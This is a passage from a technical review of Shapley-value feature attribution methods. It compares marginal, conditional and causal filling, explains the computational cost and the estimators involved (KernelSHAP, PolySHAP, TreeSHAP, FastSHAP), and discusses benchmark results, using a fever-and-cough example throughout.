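### Credit for a feature the model never uses

In the last row of the table, the model ignores the cough, yet conditional filling gives the cough 20 points. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) use this example in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue against conditional filling. Sundararajan and Najmi found the same thing on real data. They trained a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of ten features, and conditional filling gave non-zero values to the other seven.

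Including an unused feature in an explanation also changes the credit given to the features the model uses. If the explanation of the fever-only model covered only fever, fever would get 40 points. Adding cough halves that to 20. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, observed this effect in a linear model of five-year mortality, based on survey data from 25,535 people. The model used age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. When the conditional explanation included body mass index, that feature received credit and the others became relatively less important.

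Whether this is a fault depends partly on what the reader is looking for. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that a developer who deliberately left a sensitive feature out of a model could see it receive credit and think the model might be using it. Chen and colleagues see the same behaviour as a possible way to detect that the model relies on stand-ins for the sensitive feature, though they add that a simple correlation analysis could also find these stand-ins.

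Conditional filling can give a feature the wrong sign. In an example adapted from Sundararajan and Najmi, a severity score adds 100 points for pneumonia and 1 point for a cough. A third of patients have both, a third have only pneumonia and a third have only a cough. For a patient with both, the cough's value is −7.9, although a cough always raises the score. For a patient with pneumonia and no cough, the absence of a cough gets +16.1. Everyone without a cough in these data has pneumonia, so a missing cough is a sign of a high score.

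Measurements also cause a practical difficulty. If nobody else in the data has exactly the patient's temperature, or exactly her blood pressure, the only record that matches either value is her own. Whichever feature comes first then accounts for the whole gap between the average and her prediction, so all features get equal shares, whatever the model does with them. Counting patients with similar values as matches helps, but Sundararajan and Najmi found that the attributions changed with the degree of similarity required, and they saw no clear way to choose it.

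### True to the model or true to the data?

The dispute began because Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling, but their software used marginal filling as an approximation because it is much easier to compute. In an earlier version of their paper, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) tried to improve the approximation by estimating the conditional distribution in several ways, for example by assuming that the features follow a multivariate normal distribution or by giving more weight to training records that resemble the patient. Janzing and colleagues objected that marginal filling already gave the right quantity, so there was nothing to improve.

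Janzing and colleagues argue that a program's inputs cause its output, however the things they measure are related. To find the effect of one input, we should set it to the patient's value and leave the other inputs as they usually are. Patients with a fever usually cough, but typing "fever" into the program does not change the cough field. Janzing and colleagues show that the expected output after such an intervention is the marginal value function, so an input that the program ignores gets no credit.

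The argument for conditional filling is that it gives the best estimate of the model's output from the findings that are known. If a doctor knows only that the patient has a fever, her best estimate is 80, because every patient with a fever in this hospital also coughs. An estimate of 40 would include patients with a fever but no cough, whom she will never see. The choice of filling method also made a large difference when Aas and colleagues explained a model of mortgage default with 28 features from customers' bank accounts, many of them strongly correlated. They added up the Shapley values within groups of related features. For one customer, the group that raised the predicted risk most according to their method lowered it most according to the original software.

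Neither side's experiments settle whether marginal or conditional filling is better. In simulations with ten features, the original software had an average error of 1.18, compared with 0.20 for the best method of Aas and colleagues. But they measured error against the exact conditional Shapley values, so the simulations show which method estimates those values well but don't show whether people should use them. Janzing and colleagues tested both kinds of filling on linear models and found marginal filling more accurate. But they defined the correct attribution as the feature's coefficient times the difference between its value and its average, which is what marginal filling gives for any linear model.

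Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional values depends on the purpose. They call marginal values "true to the model" and conditional values "true to the data", and the labels are still in use. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both versions for prediction tasks based on US census data. For a linear model, conditional filling moves credit between correlated features. If two features have coefficients of 2 and 3, a correlation of 0.8 and values one unit above average, their Shapley values are 2.4 and 2.6 instead of 2 and 3.

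They argue for marginal filling with the example of a bank that has refused someone a loan. The applicant wants to know what to change, and changing a feature that the bank's model ignores would not help. The researchers trained a model on data from an online lender and replaced each applicant's features with the average, one at a time, starting with the feature that had the highest Shapley value. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. This is unsurprising, because in this kind of model the marginal value is the amount by which the replacement changes the log odds. The test also changed each feature without changing the others, which a real applicant often could not do.

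Chen and colleagues argue for conditional filling when a biologist is looking for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug and has little interest in the particular model. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a Lasso model, which tends to pick a few genes from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional values spread the credit back over the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. However, marginal values did about as well with an elastic net, which itself spreads weight over correlated genes. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

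Sundararajan and Najmi prefer a single reference patient. They prove that this method is the only one with a certain list of properties. For example, unused features get 0 credit, and if the model's output never falls as a feature rises, raising that feature never lowers its credit. The reference can also be chosen to suit the question. If a loan applicant can't change her age, a reference applicant of the same age ensures that age gets no credit. But the user has to pick a reference and remember what it was, and sometimes no choice stands out. In that case, they suggest averaging over many references, which is marginal filling.

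According to Chen and colleagues, Kumar and colleagues' paper on feature importance is more sceptical and treats the existence of two versions as an irreconcilable problem for Shapley values. That seems too strong if the user has a definite question. Conditional filling is unsuitable for finding out whether two features interact in the model, because its second difference can be negative for an AND model and non-zero for an additive one. But a marginal second difference is worth reporting with a count of the real patients who have the combinations it depends on, and in this hospital that count is zero.

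Conditional filling has become easier. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses models pretrained on many tables to estimate the conditional distributions this requires. It describes conditional values as the standard formulation, although the popular KernelSHAP software approximates marginal values, as Bordt and von Luxburg point out.

Another option is to report one number for a group of correlated features, as Aas and colleagues did for the bank customers. In this example, fever and cough together get 40 points under both marginal and conditional filling, so the choice of filling doesn't affect the group's total. However, the total doesn't show the interaction between the two features.

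### Adding causal knowledge

Correlation by itself does not show why two findings occur together. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes using what is known about causes among the features themselves. The value function becomes

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X = x on S)]

where "do" means bringing about the patient's values on S in the world and letting any consequences follow. Janzing and colleagues use the same notation for inputs typed into a program, where changing one input has no effect on the others. Here, changing a feature can change other features.

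Three causal structures could equally well explain the half-and-half data. An infection that is not among the features could cause both findings, fever could cause the cough, or the cough could cause the fever. The last two are medically doubtful, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

| Assumed cause | v(fever) | v(cough) | Shapley value of fever | Shapley value of cough | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
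| Infection causes both | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Fever causes cough | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Cough causes fever | 40 | 80 | 0 | 40 | 0 |

In all three rows, v is 40 with no findings set and 80 with both. If an infection causes both findings, giving someone a fever does not give them a cough, so the results are the same as with marginal filling. If fever causes the cough, giving someone a fever also gives them a cough and raises the expected output to 80, but giving them a cough does not change their chance of having a fever.

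The method also divides each feature's total effect into direct and indirect parts. Suppose fever causes the cough. If fever comes first, it adds 40 points, all indirect, because the output rises only through the cough it causes. If the cough is already present, fever adds 40 points directly. Averaged over the two orders, fever adds 20 points directly and 20 indirectly.

No amount of data of this kind could show which row is right, so the user has to supply a causal diagram. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) applies the idea to a real outcome Y, using v(S) = E[Y | do(S = x on S)]. One of its examples is how much pain a patient would be in if she received prednisone and stopped smoking. Even with a correct diagram, the available data may not determine such an effect, because an unmeasured common cause can make different effects compatible with the same observations. The paper proves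 that checking each feature separately is enough to establish that the data determine the effects for every coalition. This greatly reduces the checking, but the result depends on the diagram being right. The paper's accuracy tests also depend on this, because they compare the estimates with values calculated from a causal model learned from the data.

### Would treating the fever help the patient?

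Suppose the patient with both findings takes a drug that lowers her fever. Her Shapley value for fever was 20 or 40, depending on the value function, and ranged from 0 to 40 with causal assumptions. Deleting only the fever from her record lowers the AND model's output by 80 points, more than any of these values.

The fall of 80 points is not the effect of the drug either. Suppose an infection causes both findings and the disease risk depends only on the infection. The drug would then lower her temperature without changing her risk. The model would still return 0, because its training data included no patient with a cough and no fever. An OR model trained on the same patients would return 80. Janzing and colleagues state that their causal argument covers only the program's inputs and output. Sarpong and Commey warn that attributions become causal only under assumptions that researchers rarely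 state and that hold even more rarely.

Many users still read these explanations as causal or as facts about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME and found that 42% drew conclusions about the data from explanations of a model. In their own simulations, the explanations often gave the wrong direction or ranking for the true effects, even when the true relationship was linear and the features were independent. They recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses, then testing those by other means.

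Causal Shapley values for a real outcome come closest to answering the doctor's question, but they still average over coalitions. Suppose fever caused the cough and the patient's true risk followed the AND pattern. Curing the fever would also cure the cough and lower her risk by 80 points, but fever's causal Shapley value would be 40. To decide on treatment, the doctor needs the patient's expected risk with and without the drug. A randomised trial or a well-supported causal model can provide both estimates, and comparing them does not require dividing credit among the findings.

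## How much computation do these attributions need?

The value function for fever and cough has only four entries, so one can work out the Shapley values by hand. Each additional feature doubles the number of coalitions, so M features have 2ᴹ coalitions, which is about a million for 20 features and a billion for 30.

Background data multiply the number of model calls again, because the value for each subset of features is an average over background patients. With 100 background patients, explaining one prediction exactly takes about 105 million calls for 20 features and 107 billion for 30. If each call takes a millisecond, the explanation takes about 29 hours for 20 features and 3.4 years for 30.

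By default, LIME makes 5,000 altered copies of a patient's record, however many features there are. Running the model on them would take five seconds at the same speed. Each copy gets its own random replacement values, so the number of background patients does not affect the amount of computation either. For the AND model with a wide kernel and each finding present in half the copies, sampling noise gives each weight of 40 a standard error of about 0.6 points. Making more copies would not make LIME's weights converge to the Shapley values, because LIME estimates a different quantity.

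### Why there is no general shortcut

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) describes the general problem of computing exact Shapley values as NP-hard. A fast exact method that worked for every model would also solve a large family of problems that most computer scientists believe have no fast solution. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites a stronger result, that the problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logical puzzle.

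Computing Shapley values is linked to counting because the values add up to the prediction minus the average output. Suppose a model returns 1 if its M yes-or-no features satisfy some logical formula and 0 otherwise, and all combinations of features are equally common. Subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from the prediction gives the average output, and multiplying that average by 2ᴹ gives the number of combinations that satisfy the formula.

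Some models avoid this difficulty. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025) worked out which ones, for each way of filling in absent features, in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*. In the table, "polynomial" means that computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Model | Reference patient or marginal filling | Conditional filling |
|---|---|---|
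| Linear regression, or trees whose outputs add up | Polynomial | Hard, unless the features are independent |
| Trees that vote on a class | Hard | Hard |
| Neural networks | Hard | Hard |

Suppose three trees each check for one finding: fever, cough or breathlessness. If the model adds their outputs, it is additive and the findings don't interact. They do interact if the model takes a majority vote, which makes it the earlier model that needs any two of the three findings. One can explain each tree separately and add the Shapley values only when the model adds the trees' outputs.

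A hardness result describes the worst case, and particular networks may be easier. *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) studies networks whose weights and internal signals can only be +1 or −1. Exact Shapley values remain hard to compute for these networks even with a fixed number of layers, but can be computed in polynomial time if the layers have limited width. The proof uses tensor trains, models that process the features one after another and carry only a few numbers from each step to the next. A model that requires 100 findings is easy to write in this form because it only has to track whether any finding has been absent so far.

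VeriSHAP, an algorithm by Boetius and colleagues, computes exact Shapley values for ordinary neural networks without checking every coalition. It groups coalitions and bounds how much a feature could add to any coalition in each group. It then multiplies these bounds by each group's total weight in the Shapley formula and sums the results to get a lower and an upper bound on the Shapley value. To narrow the gap between them, it splits a group according to whether some other feature is present.

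Suppose the hospital's data have 20 columns, the AND model uses only fever and cough, and the reference patient has neither. There are 524,288 coalitions without fever. Adding fever to any of them adds between 0 and 80 points, so its Shapley value is between 0 and 80. Splitting the coalitions by cough tightens both bounds to 40, because fever always adds 80 points to coalitions that include cough and nothing to the rest, and each group carries half the weight.

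Real networks need many more splits, and in the worst case every coalition ends up in its own group. Boetius and colleagues report that VeriSHAP can handle orders of magnitude more coalitions than earlier exact methods. A user can also stop early and still have a guaranteed range, which no sampling method provides.

Causal value functions can also reduce the computation, because some coalitions must have the same value. If every path from age to the outcome passes through blood pressure, then setting both has the same effect as setting blood pressure alone. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* groups such coalitions into classes and evaluates one coalition from each. The number of classes ranges from M, the number of features, to 2ᴹ, depending on the causal diagram.

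### Sampling orders of arrival

For a model without helpful structure, one can draw a few orders of arrival at random and average what each feature adds. In the running example with background data, fever adds 20 points or 40, with equal probability. The standard deviation is 10, so after n orders the standard error is

10 / √n

A hundred orders bring it down to 1 point and 10,000 orders to 0.1.

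The number of orders needed depends on the interactions. In an additive model, each feature adds the same amount in every order, so one order is enough. In the AND model with a reference patient who has neither finding, fever adds 0 or 80 points depending on the order. The standard deviation is therefore 40 points, and the same precision takes 16 times as many orders. If the model requires ten findings instead of two, each finding adds all 80 points in a tenth of the orders and nothing in the rest. Its Shapley value is 8 points, and the standard error after 100 orders is still 2.4 points.

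An estimator can use a separate set of orders for each feature, or it can add all the features in turn and use every order for all of them. According to Chen and colleagues, separate sets make it possible to use more orders for the features whose contributions vary most. Adding all the features in turn requires only M − 1 new coalitions for each order of M features, because the empty and full coalitions are the same in every order.

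The background data need not multiply the number of model calls either, because one can draw a single background patient for each order instead of averaging over all of them. This adds noise, since the amount fever adds then also depends on which patient is drawn, and the standard deviation in the running example rises from 10 to about 39 points. But with 100 background patients, 10,000 orders with one patient each take about as many model calls as 100 orders with the full average, and the standard error falls from 1 point to 0.39.

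A simple improvement, called antithetic sampling, is to follow each order with its reverse. In the running example, fever adds 20 in one order and 40 in the other, so a single pair gives exactly 30. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison in which this method did almost as well as the best of several more complicated ones. A single pair is not always exact for interactions among three or more features. If three findings are all necessary for an 80-point increase, the last finding in each order gets all 80 points. Over an order and its reverse, the first and last findings therefore average 40 each and the middle one 0, although each Shapley value is 26.7.

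### Sampling coalitions

KernelSHAP uses the other definition of Shapley values, as the coefficients of a constrained linear fit. It evaluates v for a sample of coalitions and fits the surrogate to the resulting values. Each value helps determine every coefficient, whereas in averaging over feature orders, each value contributes to at most two features' estimates.

The sample can still be misleading. Suppose it contains only the fever-only coalition, which has a value of 40. The surrogate starts at 20, so it fits this point exactly if fever gets 20, which leaves 40 of the 60 points for cough. A sample with only the cough-only coalition would swap the two attributions. If the sample contains both of these coalitions, the fit gives each feature 30.

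These two coalitions are complements, meaning each contains exactly the features missing from the other. Paired sampling always draws a coalition together with its complement. Fumagalli and colleagues note that all the leading estimators use it, although nobody had a good explanation for how well it worked.

Part of the explanation is that Shapley values depend only on the differences in value between each coalition S and its complement. If fever and cough together have a dividend of 20 points, the difference is 20 when both are in S and 0 when they are on opposite sides. Replacing that dividend with 10 points for each finding separately gives the same differences, 20 and 10 − 10 = 0. A linear fit to paired coalitions therefore treats every pairwise interaction as if it were split equally, as the Shapley value requires.

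This does not work for three findings. Suppose all three together have a dividend of 30. When two findings are on one side and one is on the other, that dividend gives a difference of 0, but splitting it into 10 points for each finding gives 20 − 10 = 10.

Another choice is how often to draw coalitions of each size. Early versions of KernelSHAP drew them in proportion to the Shapley kernel, so with 20 features they drew coalitions of size one about five times as often as coalitions of size ten. Sampling by leverage scores, which measure how much a data point can influence a regression, draws every size equally often and corrects for this in the weights. Fumagalli and colleagues cite a guarantee by Musco and Witter that, with this method, the number of coalitions needed for a nearly optimal fit grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee covers how well the surrogate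 fits v, but not how accurate any one patient's Shapley values are, and a nearly optimal linear fit can still be poor if the features interact strongly.

### Fitting interactions to improve the single-feature values

A linear fit to a sample of coalitions is noisy because it treats interactions as errors, and these errors vary from sample to sample. PolySHAP, the method of Fumagalli and colleagues, adds products of features to the fit, then splits each product's coefficient equally among its features, so each feature still gets one number. In the AND model, a fit that includes the product has no error, so any sample with enough coalitions to determine the coefficients gives the same answer.

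Fumagalli and colleagues proved that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same estimates as PolySHAP with all pairwise products, if both use the same paired sample and it is large enough for the second-order fit. This holds even if the model also contains interactions among more than two features. PolySHAP has to include groups of three features to improve on these estimates. Adding groups of four as well made no further difference in their experiments with paired samples, but they left the proof for future work.

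The comparison covered 15 prediction tasks, with 30 cases explained from each and up to 20,000 coalitions per case. The table shows how many times smaller each method's mean squared error was than that of unpaired KernelSHAP. The last column is for RegressionMSR, which fits boosted decision trees to the sampled values and then corrects for the trees' errors.

| Task | Features | Paired KernelSHAP | PolySHAP with triples | RegressionMSR |
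|---|---|---|---|---|
| Californian house prices | 8 | 8 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Income | 14 | 11 | 700 | 20 |
| Property valuation | 15 | 5 | 10,000 | 600 |
| Image in nine patches | 9 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Film reviews | 14 | 1.5 | 2 | 4 |
| Health survey | 79 | 5 | – | 20 |
| Crime rates | 101 | 6 | – | 6 |

These are squared errors, so a 10,000-fold improvement means the typical error was 100 times smaller. Triples helped greatly with some of the tables and very little with images or text, where larger interactions may matter more. RegressionMSR had an advantage on the tables because the models it explained were themselves made of trees.

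PolySHAP needs at least as many coalitions as coefficients. With 15 features, it has 575 coefficients up to order 3, but with 101 features it has 171,801, far beyond the budget. The error can also be large when there are barely enough coalitions. For the health survey, the second-order fit had 3,160 coefficients and 3,174 coalitions, and its error without pairing was 20 times that of ordinary KernelSHAP. Paired KernelSHAP avoids this problem because it never fits the products.

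### Following a decision tree

TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, needs no sampling because it uses the structure of the trees.

In the fever-and-cough tree, the only leaf with a non-zero output is the 80 for patients with both findings, which lies behind two splits. This patient is certain to pass a split if its feature is in the coalition. Otherwise, the algorithm uses the share of training patients who take that branch, which is one half at each split. The leaf therefore contributes 80 × ½ × ½ = 20 with neither finding known, 40 with either one and 80 with both, which is the value function of the running example.

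Knowing about the fever changes its factor from ½ to 1, which adds 80 × ½ times the factor for cough. The cough factor is ½ when the cough is unknown and 1 when it is known. These two cases have equal Shapley weights, so the cough factor averages ¾ and fever gets 80 × ½ × ¾ = 30.

On longer paths, TreeSHAP saves computation by adding up the terms for coalitions of the same size. Suppose three findings, including fever, are necessary, and each has a factor of ½ when it is absent. To find fever's share, TreeSHAP needs the products of the other two findings' factors.

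| Other findings known | Sum of the products | Shapley weight of each coalition |
|---|---|---|
| None | ¼ | 1/3 |
| One | ½ + ½ = 1 | 1/6 |
| Two | 1 | 1/3 |

Multiplying the sums by the weights gives 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/3 = 7/12, so fever gets 80 × ½ × 7/12 = 23.3 points. This is a third of the 70 points between the average of 10 and the prediction of 80. A single total of 2¼ would not have been enough, because a coalition's weight depends on its size. The two coalitions of size one have the same weight, so their terms can be added together before weighting.

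A path with ten different features has 1,024 coalitions but only 11 coalition sizes. Features not on the path have no effect on the leaf, so the algorithm can ignore them. At each new split, the algorithm updates one total per size, which takes up to D steps for a tree of depth D. At the leaf, it removes each feature on the path in turn to find that feature's share. Each removal also takes up to D steps, so each leaf takes up to D² steps. For T trees of at most L leaves, the running time is O(TLD²), where the O means "up to a constant factor". The direct method takes O(TL2ᴹ) time.

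To compute pairwise values, Lundberg and colleagues run the algorithm twice for each feature, once with the feature fixed as present and once with it fixed as absent. Half the change in another feature's value is the pair's off-diagonal entry in the matrix of SHAP interaction values. The two runs give a feature's interactions with all the others, so the whole matrix takes 2M runs and O(TMLD²) time.

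In 2018, Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. At that speed, the 200 runs needed for all the pairwise values would take 16 seconds. A later algorithm, TreeSHAP-IQ, extends the approach to interactions among more than two features. In their work on tensor trains, Marzouk and colleagues proved that, with enough processors working in parallel, the running time for tree ensembles grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

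The 2018 algorithm, TreeSHAP, gets its speed partly from how it fills in absent features. When a tree splits on an absent feature, TreeSHAP averages the branches, weighting each by the share of patients who take it. Lundberg and colleagues wanted the expected output given the known features, but this average only approximates it when features are correlated. In the earlier hospital example, 45% of patients have both fever and cough, 45% have neither, 5% have only fever and 5% have only cough. Marginal and conditional filling both give fever and cough 22 points each. TreeSHAP gives fever 38 and cough 6 if the tree splits on fever first, and the reverse if it splits on cough first.

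This is the same dependence on the tree's layout that Lundberg and colleagues criticised in the Saabas method. It arises because the algorithm uses a feature's value only where the tree splits on that feature. At the root, for example, it still estimates that half of patients have a fever, even when given that the patient has a cough.

A later version, interventional TreeSHAP, avoids the problem by using marginal filling with background patients, though it needs more computation as the number of these patients grows. Of the 24 algorithms surveyed by Chen and colleagues, only three have neither bias nor sampling noise: interventional TreeSHAP, LinearSHAP for linear models, and a method for a specially designed shallow network. DeepSHAP, a fast approximation for neural networks, has no sampling noise but is biased, so running it again would not reveal or reduce its error.

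### Larger groups and longer inputs

Interaction indices need no additional model calls if the values of all the coalitions are already available, but they do if coalitions have to be sampled. In the model that needs any two of three findings, fever's contribution has a standard deviation of 38 points, while the second difference for fever and cough is either 80 or −80 points. After 100 draws, the standard error is 3.8 points for fever's contribution and 8 points for the interaction between fever and cough. Each second difference also takes four coalition values to compute, instead of the two needed for a contribution.

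The number of groups to estimate also grows quickly. A hundred features form 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3.9 million groups of four. The open-source library shapiq contains estimators for Shapley values and interaction indices, as well as tables of precomputed coalition values for testing them. Fumagalli and colleagues used some of these tables in their comparison and built PolySHAP on shapiq.

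For language models, the features may be hundreds of words, so even listing the groups is impossible. SPEX and its successor ProxySPEX rely on most groups having no effect. They represent the value function by its Fourier coefficients. For the AND model with a reference patient who has neither finding, this means writing

v = 20 + 20a + 20b + 20ab

where a is +1 if fever is in the coalition and −1 if not, and b does the same for cough. If a text had 1,000 words and the output depended on two of them in this way, only four of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ coefficients would differ from zero. The difficulty is to find them from a small sample.

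ProxySPEX fits decision trees to the sampled outputs, then extracts the coefficients from the trees. Fumagalli and colleagues report that ProxySPEX does better than KernelSHAP with fewer than five coalitions per feature, and about as well with more. It therefore suits models that take a lot of computation to run and have long inputs. If the output depended a little on very many combinations of features, no short list of coefficients would describe it, and the trees could miss much of what the model does.

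### Learning to explain

When there are thousands of patients whose predictions need explaining, it can be worth training a second model to produce the explanations. FastSHAP trains a neural network that takes a patient's record and returns all the Shapley values at once. Enouen and Liu describe its training objective as the KernelSHAP fit averaged over many patients, so training doesn't require correct Shapley values as targets. Training takes many model calls, but each explanation afterwards takes a single pass through the network. The user has to trust that the network has learned to explain patients like the one in question. A sampling method can reduce its error for an unusual patient by drawing more coalitions, but running FastSHAP's network again gives the same estimate.

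InstaSHAP, by Enouen and Liu, makes a stronger assumption. It trains an additive model in which each term depends only on a single feature or a small group of features. The Shapley values then follow from splitting each term equally among its features. On artificial data with ten features, InstaSHAP estimated Shapley values more accurately than FastSHAP. Enouen and Liu generated these data from a model whose interactions involve a limited number of features, which suits their method.

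Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on the data. For hourly bicycle rentals, a neural network left 6.6% of the variance unexplained. An additive model using only single features left 17.4% unexplained, but one with small groups left 6.2%. For classifying photographs of birds into 200 species, the network was right 65.0% of the time. The additive model was right 33.2% of the time with single patches and 46.8% with three-by-three blocks. Explanations from the additive bird model would leave out much of what the network uses.

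Heidari and Rabusseau designed their surrogate for molecules, treating each atom as a feature. It is a tensor network, a set of small tables linked in the same pattern as the atoms. They fit it to one molecule's value function using a sample of coalitions. They then compute the Shapley values using Owen's result that each is the average slope of the multilinear extension. For n features, the slope is a polynomial in t of degree at most n − 1, so n points determine it. With only fever and cough, the slope is linear in t, so two points are enough.

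The results had a cosine similarity of more than 0.99 to the exact Shapley values with as few as 50 model calls. Competing methods needed 10 to 100 times as many. Cosine similarity compares only the proportions between the values, so estimates that were all half the correct size would still score 1. The surrogate also assumes that interactions are mostly local, because any joint effect of two distant atoms must pass through the links between them. Heidari and Rabusseau acknowledge that a model with many long-range interactions may need larger tables or a different pattern of links.

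## How do the methods perform on models with known interactions and on medical data?

We can check an explanation of the fever-and-cough model because we know its formula, but we don't know the true effects inside a random forest trained on hospital records. Researchers therefore test explanation methods on models they built themselves, and use medical data to see whether the interactions make sense to doctors.

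### A benchmark built from additive models

Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, built models as sums of parts, where each part uses one feature or a small group. The output of each part is its true contribution to the prediction. They generated 2,000 random formulas with between 2 and 1,024 features and interactions among up to three, such as

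x₁ + exp(x₄) + log(x₁x₄) + x₄/x₁

They also trained models with this structure on real data about Boston house prices, reoffending (COMPAS), loan repayment (FICO) and handwritten digits (MNIST).

LIME and SHAP return one number per feature, but a true contribution may belong to a pair of features. To compare the two, Carmichael and Scheirer link each part of the model to the features it uses and treat everything connected by these links as one group. For each group, they compare the sum of the true contributions with the sum of the explanation's scores. If a model has one term for age and another for fever and cough together, they compare the first term with the score for age and the second with the sum of the scores for fever and cough. Adding a term for cough and age would merge all three features into one group.

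The error in the table is the cosine distance between the two lists of totals. It is 0 if the totals are in the right proportions, 1 if the lists are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Doubling every contribution would not change the error. SHAPR is SHAP with the conditional filling of Aas and colleagues.

| Data and model | LIME | SHAP | SHAPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, additive model | 0.709 | 0.001 | 0.111 |
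| Boston, neural network | 0.182 | 0.001 | 0.209 |
| COMPAS, additive model | 0.781 | 0.000 | – |
| COMPAS, neural network | 0.062 | 0.001 | – |
| FICO, additive model | 0.949 | 0.003 | – |
| FICO, neural network | 0.193 | 0.001 | – |
| MNIST, neural network | 0.253 | 0.049 | 0.175 |

On the random formulas, SHAP again did best, but every method got worse with more features, more interactions and larger interacting groups. Carmichael and Scheirer argue that nobody should expect a method that fails on these models to work on ordinary neural networks, which contain more and larger interactions.

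The averages for the random formulas do not all cover the same models. SHAP produced explanations for 91% of the formulas and LIME for 39%. LIME usually failed because its altered inputs fell outside the range where a formula was defined. Its error appeared to fall as the number of features rose, because it could handle only the simpler of the larger formulas.

### Does the matching favour SHAP?

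The matching gives SHAP a large advantage. In the AND model with background data, the true contribution of fever and cough together is 80, and their Shapley values are 30 each. Carmichael and Scheirer add back the average of the true contribution, 20, so the total is exactly right. The total would also be right if fever got all 60 points and cough got none.

The same holds for any model in the benchmark. When a model is a sum of parts, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its values for each part, and its value is 0 for any part that does not use it. The values in a group therefore add up to the group's true contribution minus its average. With marginal filling and the same background data throughout, exact Shapley values would have an error of 0 however strongly the features interacted.

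SHAP's errors must therefore come from estimation. The benchmark used KernelSHAP, which samples coalitions when there are many features, and interactions make such estimates noisier. This could explain why SHAP did worse on formulas with more interactions. In the formula above, SHAP's total for x₁ and x₄ moved far from the true total as one of the values approached 0. These two features account for the entire output, so exact Shapley values would have matched the true total. The cause may be numerical, since x₄/x₁ becomes very large when x₁ is close to 0.

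LIME gets no comparable correction. The benchmark multiplies each LIME weight by the feature's value and leaves out the intercept. For example, if one part of a model squares a measurement of 3, its true contribution is 9. The tangent line at that point has a slope of 6 and an intercept of −9, so it gives the right output, but the benchmark counts its contribution as 18 and penalizes LIME for an error unrelated to interactions.

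Carmichael and Scheirer recognise that matching can overrate an explanation, since one that put the whole output into one group would get a perfect but uninformative score. They therefore also report how closely the matched features overlap. This measure is 1 when every part uses a single feature, and ½ when every part uses a pair that the explanation splits into two scores. It was 0.979 for the Boston data, so nearly all the parts there used one feature, and we can learn little about interactions from LIME's error of 0.709.

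The digits are a better test because each part of that network uses two neighbouring pixels. LIME's error on the digits was about five times SHAP's. But the benchmark still measures only the total for each pair, so it cannot show whether either method reveals that the pixels interact.

Conditional filling probably causes some of SHAPR's errors on real data, because it moves credit between correlated features, which makes the attributions differ from the model's own terms. It does not explain why SHAPR also handled interactions badly in the random formulas, where the features were independent.

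The benchmark also gives a reason not to judge explanations by fit alone, because methods that reproduced the predictions more closely did not always give more accurate contributions. Carmichael and Scheirer compared the two measures for each dataset and model, and found rank correlations from 0.2 to 1.0.

### Finding the right pairs

Sejong Oh tested interaction scores directly in *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026), using functions of eight features. These included a function with no interactions, one with two products, one with a three-way product and one in which two features interact only when a third is high. Oh ran the methods on the functions themselves and on random forests, boosted trees and neural networks trained on 3,000 noisy examples of each function. If a method succeeds on a function but fails on a model trained on it, the model may have learned something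 different from the function.

Eight features form 28 pairs. For each prediction, each method ranked the pairs by the size of their interaction, and Oh counted how many of the top k were correct, where k is the number of pairs that truly interact. The table gives the average proportion correct over the seven functions with interactions. The last column gives the results for Oh's own score, which takes the second difference for two features while all the others keep their values from the case being explained.

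| Model explained | n-Shapley values | SHAP interaction values | Oh's pair score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True function | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Random forest | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Boosted trees | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Neural network | 0.95 | – | 0.86 |

The established indices were right 91% to 95% of the time on trained models, slightly more often than Oh's method. When Oh averaged the scores over many predictions, all three methods ranked the true pairs first for every function. Friedman's H-statistic, an older measure of interaction across a whole dataset, scored only 0.54 for boosted trees and 0.15 for neural networks.

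Some of the errors came from the models. On the function with no interactions, the methods correctly gave every pair of features a score of 0, but they found small interactions in the models trained on it. A doctor who saw a weak interaction in an explanation could not tell whether it existed in the patients or only in the model.

Interacting pairs were harder to find when there were more features. In Oh's tests with five interacting pairs among 10 to 200 features, SHAP interaction values recovered 74% to 84% of the pairs, with the lowest percentage at 200 features. Oh's score recovered 61% to 77%.

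### Six labels for how a feature acts

Oh's main proposal is to describe how each feature acts in a prediction. To label fever, the method runs the model on four inputs for each background patient:

- the patient being explained
- the same patient with the background patient's fever value
- the background patient with the explained patient's fever value
- the background patient unchanged

Oh measures fever's standalone effect by giving the background patient the explained patient's fever value, and its effect in context by replacing the explained patient's fever value with the background patient's. The effect of the other features is the difference in prediction between the explained patient with the replaced fever value and the unchanged background patient. Oh averages each effect over the background patients.

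The table applies this to the running example, in which the four combinations of findings are equally common in the background data.

| Model and patient | Fever alone | Fever in context | Other features | Label for fever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, both findings | 20 | 20 | 20 | Standalone |
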